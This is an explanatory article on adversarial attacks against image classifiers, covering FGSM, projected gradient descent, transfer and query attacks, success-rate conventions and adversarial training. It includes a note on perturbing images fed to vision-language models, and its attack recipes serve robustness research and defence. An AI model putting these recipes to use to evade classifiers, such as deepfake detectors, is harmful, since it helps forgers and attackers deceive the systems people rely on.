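# Projected gradient descent and transfer attacks on image classifiers

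## The attack problem, and how success is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the alteration is usually a pattern added to the pixels that is too faint for a person to notice but changes the label the model returns. When the attacker can inspect the model, the standard way to compute the pattern is projected gradient descent (PGD). An attacker without that access can compute the pattern on another model and rely on it to fool the target as well, which is called a transfer attack. Alternatively, the attacker can send trial images to the target and use the outputs to find a pattern that works. Researchers use the same methods to test how robust a model is, and their results depend on conventions that differ from paper to paper.

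### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function f that takes pixel values and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 pixel values (224 × 224 × 3), which software usually scales to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, returns 1,000 scores for each image.

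The usual measure of how wrong the scores are during training is the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, using the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight to choose the direction.

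An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the pixels. The resulting input gradient has one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in training, can also compute this one with little computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the signs of the input gradient, and PGD takes many smaller steps.

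### The first reports

Research on inputs designed to evade a classifier goes back at least to 2004. The current interest dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name. Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest change to the image, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network return that label. The exact problem is hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label. They then searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change. The method worked on every network and every image they tried. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label several unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, less than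 two of the 255 steps between black and white.

Small adversarial changes can lower a classifier's accuracy more than much larger random noise, so size alone does not explain their effect. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation near 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

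Szegedy and colleagues also found that the errors carried over to other networks, but their results show that a transfer rate means very little without the size of the perturbation. In their cleanest test, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half, trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and trained a third on the other. They then altered test images until the first network got all of them wrong. These images produced an error of 26.2% on the second network and 5.9% on the third, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The effect on the third network was therefore real but small. When they scaled the same perturbations up from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while those for noise stayed below 3%.

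### What the attacker may change

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that causes an error. Most later researchers fix the size in advance and search for the most damaging change within it. For an image x with true label y, a loss L and a perturbation δ, the problem is to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the allowed changes form a ball whose shape depends on the norm used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel value change by up to ε regardless of the others. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread thinly over the whole image or concentrate in a few pixels.

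Image files usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why ℓ∞ budgets are given in 255ths. Under a budget of 4/255, a mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere from 124 to 132. Under 8/255 the range is 120 to 136, and under 16/255 it is 112 to 144, a shift of about 6% of the full scale in either direction. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses 4/255, following RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses 8/255. Work on transfer has tended to use 16/255, as in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

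Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable, but simple arithmetic helps relate them. On a 224-pixel colour image, changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. An ℓ2 budget of 3, spread evenly, allows a change of about 2/255 per value. The meaning of a budget also depends on the scale of the inputs. In a well-known early example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed GoogLeNet's prediction with ε = 0.007. This was the size of one 8-bit step in that network's input units, but on a 0-to-1 scale one step is about 0.004. Attacks also compute fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files round off, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving the perturbed images in a standard format before testing whether they transfer.

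Limiting the norm of a change rests on the working assumption that a small enough change leaves the image's true class the same, so any change in the predicted label is the model's mistake. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm-bounded changes are a poor match for what real attackers do. They defend the convention because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though withstanding the former does not imply withstanding the latter. Norms also measure visibility poorly. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks under the same ℓ∞ limit differed a great deal on perceptual measures.

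### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss on that label instead of raising the loss on the true one. Zhao and colleagues point out that the targeted goal is strictly harder because it needs a specific direction of change, whereas an untargeted attack can use any of many. With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so the two goals are the same. Mamede and colleagues attack detectors that classify faces as real or manipulated, and they count as successes only manipulated images that pass as real, since a forger gains nothing from the opposite error.

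Attackers also differ in their access to the target model, the one they are trying to fool. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, give realistic cases for the levels below full access:

| Access | What the attacker gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full (white-box) | Weights, gradients and outputs | A researcher testing a published model |
| Scores | The scores for all classes, or for the top few, on each image sent | An online image-labelling service |
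| Labels only | The predicted class on each image sent | A face-recognition tool that answers match or no match |
| None | Nothing before the final attempt | A malware author who cannot query the victim's scanner |

Attacks that work from scores or labels are called query attacks. The provider may limit or charge for queries, and thousands of near-identical images may look suspicious. Queries can be unlimited in some settings, for instance when the model runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave that hides the weights. Most authors call every level below full access black-box. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, reserve that term for attackers with no access and call query attacks gray-box, so the term alone does not establish what an attacker could do.

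An attacker with no access to the target model usually still knows something about it. In the setting Zhao and colleagues describe as most common, the attacker's own model has a different architecture from the target but is trained on the same public dataset. Suya and colleagues note that the success rate can fall sharply when the two models' training data have little in common.

Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. A model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. This argument applies only if the model is robust, which the failure of a particular white-box attack does not establish. The model's gradients can mislead an attacker even when adversarial examples exist, which is called gradient masking.

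### Transfer, universal perturbations and model theft

An adversarial example transfers when an attacker crafts it on one model, the surrogate, and another model, the target, also misclassifies it. The attacker has full access to the surrogate and can use its gradients, but a transfer attack uses none of the target's gradients. A universal perturbation is a single δ that causes errors on many different images. A perturbation may be universal without transferring to other models, or transfer without being universal.

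Model theft is an attempt to reconstruct the target from its answers to queries. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues observe in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that a thief with a close enough copy can attack any model that is vulnerable in the white-box setting, so success would reveal little about whether independently trained models share weaknesses. In practice, model theft and transfer attacks overlap, because some attackers train their surrogates on labels obtained from the target. The MNIST experiment with disjoint halves is clearly a transfer attack, because neither network had any contact with the other or with its data.

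### Several meanings of "success rate"

A model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because checking every perturbation is intractable. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the attack makes the model misclassify 30 of 100 images it originally classified correctly, those 30 are not robust, but the others may have survived only because the attack was too weak.

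Papers on attacks usually report a success rate, but they define success differently. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) classifies the definitions by whether they compare the new prediction with the old prediction, the true label of the original image, or the true label of the altered image. All three agree if the model classified the original image correctly and the alteration leaves the true class unchanged. Small perturbation budgets are meant to keep the true class unchanged, but any model that makes ordinary mistakes will misclassify some original images.

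Suppose a target model misclassifies 20 of 100 clean images, and an attack makes it misclassify four of the other 80 (5%). Suppose also that the surrogate classifies the same 80 correctly and that the attack fools it on 60 of them, including those four.

| What counts as a success | Out of | Rate | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from the true label | All 100 images | 24%, if the old errors persist | Wang and colleagues |
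| Prediction differs from the one on the clean image | All 100 images | 4% to 24% | Djilani and colleagues |
| Prediction is wrong, and the target was right before | 80 images | 5% | Mamede and colleagues |
| Prediction is wrong, both models were right before, and the attack fooled the surrogate | 60 images | 6.7% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The changed-prediction rate is a range because a perturbation may also move a misclassified image to another wrong label or to the right one, and both changes count. Robust accuracy in the example is at most 76%.

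Zhao and colleagues reach the 5% figure differently. They compare predictions with the true label, but only on 5,000 images that all four of their standard models classified correctly before the attack. This excludes errors those four models already made, but the separately trained robust models in the same study may have misclassified some of these images even without an attack.

Gaps like the one between 24% and 5% also appear in published experiments. One of the classifiers in the 2013 MNIST experiments was a heavily constrained linear model that misclassified 21.2% of its own clean training images. Its error on perturbed versions of those images, crafted on a small neural network, was 21.1%. Counting that error as a transfer rate would credit the attack with fooling the model on a fifth of all images, although it had no visible effect compared with the clean error. The benchmark by Wang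 and colleagues contains a probable modern case. Three basic attacks score 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against a target that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on perturbed images crafted against the model as it learned. The same three score 32.8%, 17.7% and 37.4% against Inception-v3, an ordinary network. Since attacks of such different strength score within a point of each other on the adversarially trained target, most of the 40% probably consists of images that the model gets wrong anyway.

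No single definition of success suits every purpose. The operator of a deployed system has reason to care about all errors, including those the model makes without an attack. To study transfer, Tramèr and colleagues exclude both those ordinary mistakes and attacks that fail on the surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a similar quantity, the fooling rate, as the field's most popular measure of transfer. It is the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. Such filtering can make a weak attack look strong. If an attack fools the surrogate on only ten of 80 images, and five of those also fool the target, its fooling rate is 50% even though it succeeded against both models on only five of the 80 images.

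The success rate also depends on the number of attempts per image. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors and used each in turn as a surrogate against the others. Averaged over surrogates, the success rate was 7.21% for one attack method and 19.52% for another. They then counted an image as broken if any surrogate, under either method, produced a version that fooled the target. The rate rose to 64.48%, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or were trained on all of its manipulated training images. An attacker could match that figure only by querying the target with the candidates one after another, or by knowing beforehand which surrogate would work for which image.

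## The projected gradient descent attack, step by step

A white-box attacker can compute the input gradient but still has to search a large set of allowed changes for the one that raises the loss most. If the loss were linear, a short formula using the gradient would give the best change. FGSM applies that formula once, treating the loss as linear across the whole perturbation budget. PGD applies it in small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

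### The best change to a linear loss

Write L(x + δ) for the loss on the perturbed image and g for the input gradient at x. When δ is small,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ,

where the inner product g · δ is the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixel values. The attacker cannot alter L(x), so the task is to make g · δ as large as the budget allows.

An ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, so pixel value i adds at most ε|gᵢ|, and it adds that much when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this everywhere gives

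δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁.

Under an ℓ2 budget, it pays to spend more of the change where the gradient is larger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along g. The best change is then

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

For example, take g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1. The best ℓ∞ change is (0.1, −0.1), which gains 0.7, and the best ℓ2 change is (0.06, −0.08), which gains 0.5.

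*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that the gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. For an ℓp budget, the dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so an ℓ∞ budget uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient and an ℓ2 budget uses the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, uses the ℓ∞ norm, and the best change puts the entire budget on the pixel value with the largest gradient.

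These gains are exact only for a linear loss. A loss with two pixels shows how far off they can be. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels, each between −1 and 1, and let

L(u, v) = u + v − 2uv.

The gradient is (1 − 2v, 1 − 2u), which equals (1, 1) at the unperturbed image (0, 0). The linear approximation there is u + v, so the formula gives (1, 1), with a predicted gain of 2. The actual loss at (1, 1) is 0, the same as at the start, because the −2uv term cancels u + v. The highest loss in the square is 2, at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the linear approximation predicts no gain.

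### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions. Earlier researchers had attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

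Random noise lacks this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude m and each input moves up or down by ε at random, the sum typically changes by about εm√n. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the aligned change shifts the sum about 388 times as much as noise of the same size.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the sign formula gives the exact ℓ∞ change that does the most damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They expected deep networks to be vulnerable for the same reason, because designers choose components that behave nearly linearly to make training easier.

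Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the predicted rate of growth. Weights usually start as random values with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, so a typical weight shrinks as 1/√d. The total effect therefore grows as d × 1/√d, or √d. A 224×224 colour image has 192 times as many values as a 28×28 MNIST digit, so the effect should be about 14 times as large, rather than 192 times as the original argument implied. The proof covers most standard architectures before training begins. In experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but strong enough regularisation of the gradients removed it.

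Researchers disagree about how well the linear approximation fits trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that a network's average gradient norm closely tracks its vulnerability. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) took 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and moved in a straight line from each clean image to its adversarial version. The score of the attacker's chosen class changed almost linearly along the way, with a correlation above 0.9.

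*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow one linear formula within each of many small regions. The paper found that clean images and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, and that networks are significantly more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The finding rules out the strict version, in which one linear formula covers the whole path between the two images. But a path can cross many regions while the overall slope of the network's output changes little, and Carlini and Wagner's correlation suggests that this often happens.

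### One step, then several

FGSM is the ℓ∞ formula applied to a real network:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

with any value outside the valid range clipped back into it. The attack needs a single backpropagation. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a maxout network, a type of deep network popular at the time, misclassify 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues offered it as a demonstration of linearity and a cheap source of training images. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it to measure robustness, because it was never meant to be a strong attack and many defences that stop it fail against others.

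Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the step with a much smaller size α and clipped the result after each one, so that no pixel value ended up more than ε from its original. They called this the basic iterative method, and others call it iterated FGSM. In Chan's (2020) lecture slides, each step maximises a new linear approximation of the loss, made at the current image, over a small box around that image, so the approximation only has to hold over a distance of α instead of ε.

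Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel value by one level out of 255 per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the budget in pixel levels, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8/255 and 20 for 16/255. They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception-v3 as the target. FGSM roughly halved accuracy at the smallest budget, 2/255, but larger budgets made little further difference until 32/255. The iterated attack lowered accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48/255.

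In the two-pixel example, steps of 0.25 from (0, 0) lead to (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 0.375, and then to (0.5, 0.5), where it is 0.5. This is higher than FGSM's final loss of 0, but only a quarter of the loss at the best corners. The attack stalls at (0.5, 0.5) because the gradient there is (0, 0), so every later step has length zero. The point is a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

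### The full algorithm

A random start usually avoids this kind of stall. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) combined a random start with iterated steps and made the combination the standard attack for both testing and adversarial training. Projected gradient descent is a much older method for optimisation under constraints. It is called "descent" here because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

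The inputs are an image x with label y, a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of starts R.

1. Draw a random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
2. Compute the input gradient g of the loss at the current image, x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ for an ℓ∞ budget, or α · g / ‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget.
4. Project δ back onto the ball ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
5. Clip every value of x + δ to between 0 and 1, and adjust δ to match.
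6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until they have run T times.
7. If the model misclassifies x + δ, return it. Otherwise go back to step 1, up to R starts in all.

An attacker who wants the highest loss, not just any error, completes all R starts and keeps the best result. This takes about T × R gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

The projection in step 4 replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it, as the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, define it. Both common norms have a simple formula:

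- For ℓ∞, limit each component separately: δᵢ ← min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ)).
- For ℓ2, shrink the whole vector if it is too long: δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂).

An ℓ2 perturbation of length 4 under a budget of 3, for instance, keeps its direction while every component shrinks by a quarter. For ℓ∞, Kurakin and colleagues merge the projection with the pixel clipping. On the 0-to-1 scale, their rule for each value x′ᵢ of the perturbed image is

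x′ᵢ ← min(1, xᵢ + ε, max(0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ)).

Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts at 250 can therefore range from 242 to 255. With an ℓ2 budget, scaling and then clipping always gives an allowed image, although it may not be the nearest one.

Carlini and Wagner avoid clipping to the pixel range by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and letting the optimiser adjust w freely. They also round the finished image to whole 8-bit values. If rounding undoes the attack, they change one pixel value at a time by a single level until the attack works again. This repair never failed in their experiments. Sign steps of 1/255 from a clean 8-bit image already produce whole 8-bit values, but a random start usually introduces fractions.

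Starting the two-pixel attack from (0.3, 0), with the same step of 0.25, breaks the symmetry that caused the stall:

| Step | (u, v) | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | (1, 0.4) |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.25) | 0.525 | (0.5, −0.1) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (1, −0.6) |
| 3 | (1, −0.25) | 1.25 | (1.5, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | (2, −1) |
| 5 | (1, −0.75) | 1.75 | (2.5, −1) |
| 6 | (1, −1) | 2 | (3, −1) |

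After the first step, u is above 0.5, so the second component of the gradient turns negative and v starts to fall. The third step would take u to 1.05, and the projection returns it to 1. At (1, −1) the gradient still points out of the square, so the projection cancels every further step. Starting from the mirror-image point (0, 0.3) leads to the other maximum, (−1, 1), where the loss is also 2. In a real network, nobody knows the highest possible loss in advance, and this example doesn't show whether PGD comes close to it.

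The name PGD does not always imply a random start. Carlini and colleagues consider PGD nearly identical to iterated FGSM except for the random start. But the short PGD program in Wong's course notes, *Adversarial* (2022), starts with no perturbation. Chan also uses the name for iterated sign steps and treats noise as optional.

The same loop works on any model that is differentiable with respect to its input pixels, not only classifiers. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used it in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* to perturb the images given to two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. The attack reduced both models' accuracy. Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy fell less, although it was lower than LLaVA-1.5's without an attack.

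### Step size, number of steps and restarts

A sign step moves each pixel value by α, and Mądry and colleagues give this as their reason for using sign steps. An unscaled gradient can be tiny by comparison. In *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, Liu and Tsang (2020) found that most of its components on MNIST were between 0.00001 and 0.0001, while one 8-bit level is about 0.004. Dividing the gradient by its length, as the ℓ2 step does, would also fix the scale.

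Taking the sign of the gradient discards information about which pixels matter most. Liu and Tsang kept some of it by replacing each component with a whole number roughly proportional to its size, so that pixels with larger gradients moved further. Against an adversarially trained MNIST model, the lowest accuracy over five runs of 200 steps was 92.17% with their method and 92.56% with ordinary PGD. Using the sign apparently weakens the attack only slightly, at least on that model.

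In T steps of size α, the attack can move each pixel by at most T × α. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3. That is enough to reach the edge of the ball from its centre, but a pixel that starts 0.3 below its original value needs 60 steps to reach 0.3 above it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they trained against 7 steps of 2/255 and used 20 such steps for their hardest test. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the 7-step attack and 45.8% under the 20-step attack.

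Their results for an adversarially trained MNIST network separate the effect of more steps from that of more starts:

| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Adding steps and restarting the attack both made it stronger. Running the 40-step attack 20 times lowered accuracy more than a single run of 100 steps, though it required eight times as many gradient computations. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate no longer rises, and trying several step sizes.

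More steps cannot make up for a poor step size. In the two-pixel example, steps of size 1 move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both components of the gradient are −1, then back to (0, 0), and this cycle repeats forever. Even a reasonable step size with a random start can produce such a cycle. From (0.9, 0.8), steps of size 0.25 end up alternating between (0.65, 0.55) and (0.4, 0.3), and the loss never exceeds 0.5.

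Auto-PGD is a variant that adjusts the step size during the run, which can break such cycles. Croce and Hein (2020) describe it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and checks progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and it did not halve the step size at that check. After each reduction, the search resumes from the best point so far. In the cycle above, the better of the two points is (0.65, 0.55). Plain sign steps of 0.125 from there lead to (0.525, 0.425), then to (0.65, 0.3), and on to the maximum at (1, −1).

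Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, search along the gradient at every iteration for the step length that raises the attacker's objective most, instead of using a fixed step. They stop once the objective barely changes. Against non-linear classifiers, they also run the attack from a second starting point, a random example of the opposite class projected into the allowed set around the image. This starts the search in a more promising direction than random noise might.

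### Aiming at a chosen class

For a targeted attack on class t, which lowers the loss on t, the ℓ∞ step becomes

δ ← δ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + δ), t)),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The projection and clipping stay the same.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced a targeted version because many untargeted errors on ImageNet are uninteresting, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They set the target t to the class with the lowest predicted probability on the clean image. The model misclassified most of the attacked images even at fairly small perturbation budgets, but this does not show how many it classified as t.

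Targeted attacks are also useful when the attacker would accept any wrong class. The attacker can target each wrong class in turn and keep whichever attempt works. Carlini and Wagner describe this as slower but often more accurate than a single untargeted attack. On the MNIST network in the table above, a targeted attack with 40 steps and one start reduced accuracy to 92.7%, versus 93.2% for the untargeted version. Croce and Hein include targeted runs against nine wrong classes in their standard set of attacks.

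### Cross-entropy or a margin loss

The attacker does not have to maximise the loss used in training. Let zᵢ be the model's score for class i, and pᵢ the probability that softmax assigns to it. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the model is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every coefficient is close to zero. With two classes and a lead of 20 in the scores, the coefficients are about two billionths. Taking the sign or normalising removes the effect of scale, so a tiny gradient does no harm in itself. The attack fails when the computer rounds the gradient to zero, because no direction is left to follow.

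Croce and Hein demonstrated this failure on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost all components of its input gradient were exactly zero, and PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective. Dividing all the scores by a constant makes the probabilities less extreme without changing any prediction. After this rescaling, the same attack gave a much lower estimate of the model's robust accuracy.

A margin loss uses the scores directly:

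M = (the highest score among the wrong classes) − z_y.

M is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of two scores, with no probabilities to shrink it. Carlini and Wagner use a targeted version, which minimises the highest other score minus the score of the target class t. This loss stops decreasing once class t leads by κ. With κ = 0, the attack only has to change the predicted label to t, while a larger κ requires the model to be confident in the error.

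They chose this form after comparing seven objectives. Their attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times the objective. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes and the tanh substitution, both cross-entropy and the margin loss always succeeded, but the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss. They explain that the cross-entropy gradient is tiny near the clean image and hundreds of thousands of times larger near the adversarial one, so no single value of c suits the whole search. PGD has no such constant, so this explanation does not apply to it.

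The more effective loss for PGD depends on the model. On the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was slightly more damaging. It left 93.2% accuracy on MNIST after 40 steps, compared with 94.0% for the margin loss. On CIFAR-10 it left 45.8% after 20 steps, compared with 46.8% for the margin loss after 30. Croce and Hein found the opposite on average across 43 models built to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With their best fixed step size, ε/4, and a momentum term, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss. Auto-PGD lowered these figures to 54.00% and 49.46%, so for these models the choice of loss mattered more than the rule for the step size.

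The margin still depends on the scale of the scores, so a model with extreme scores could in principle make the attack fail as well. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which makes the loss independent of scale. On average this ratio did about as well as the plain margin, but on individual models the plain margin was up to 21% worse than the ratio and never more than 5% better.

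## Is projected gradient descent the strongest first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses the input gradient but no higher derivatives. FGSM and PGD are both first-order attacks, and Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is, in practice, about as strong as such an attack can be. They called it a "universal" first-order adversary. Their argument runs as follows:

- From different random starts, PGD reaches many different local maxima, but the loss is nearly the same at all of them.
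- Other methods that use only gradients will therefore not find a much higher loss than PGD does.
- A network trained to resist PGD will therefore resist every first-order attack.

They presented the claim about other gradient methods as a conjecture, and conceded that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist. They compared their position to modern cryptography, where a scheme only has to withstand attackers with realistic computing power. Likewise, a maximum that no gradient method can find would not help a first-order attacker.

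### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on clean images. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the worst-case loss:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the attack problem, and the outer minimisation is the training problem. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it.

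Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum. For each batch, PGD perturbs the images using the current weights, and an ordinary training step then updates the weights using the perturbed images. With the 7 PGD steps used on CIFAR-10, each weight update needs eight backpropagations instead of one.

This procedure treats the perturbation as fixed during the weight update, although a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is legitimate. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

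∇φ(θ) = ∇L(f_θ(x + δ*), y),

where both gradients are with respect to the weights and δ* stays fixed. A small enough step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

Real networks do not meet these conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks. PGD also finds local maxima, which may be lower than the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks have measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one, and that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, where the theorem applies. A weight update can then reduce the highest loss in that region while a perturbation elsewhere still causes a higher loss.

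Another problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose the loss is θδ, with a single weight θ and δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ attains it, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to θ. A step against that gradient makes θ negative, which raises |θ|. This contradicts a corollary in which Mądry and colleagues claim that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is non-zero. Ties matter here because they report many separate maxima with nearly equal loss. Still, the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily during their training runs, so the gap in the theory did not prevent progress against PGD.

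Their results on CIFAR-10 compare three ways of training the same wide network. The figures are accuracies under white-box attack with a budget of 8/255:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Perturbed with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training against FGSM gave no protection against PGD. The network did better on FGSM images than on clean ones because it had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. Training against PGD could fail in the same way against a much stronger first-order attack, so the value of the defence depends on there being no such attack. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, strengthening PGD with more steps and restarts lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy only from 93.2% to 89.3%, using up to 50 times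 as much computation.

### How similar the local maxima are

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started from 100,000 random points around each image and continued until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly and had no outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and their directions were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped on the line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point.

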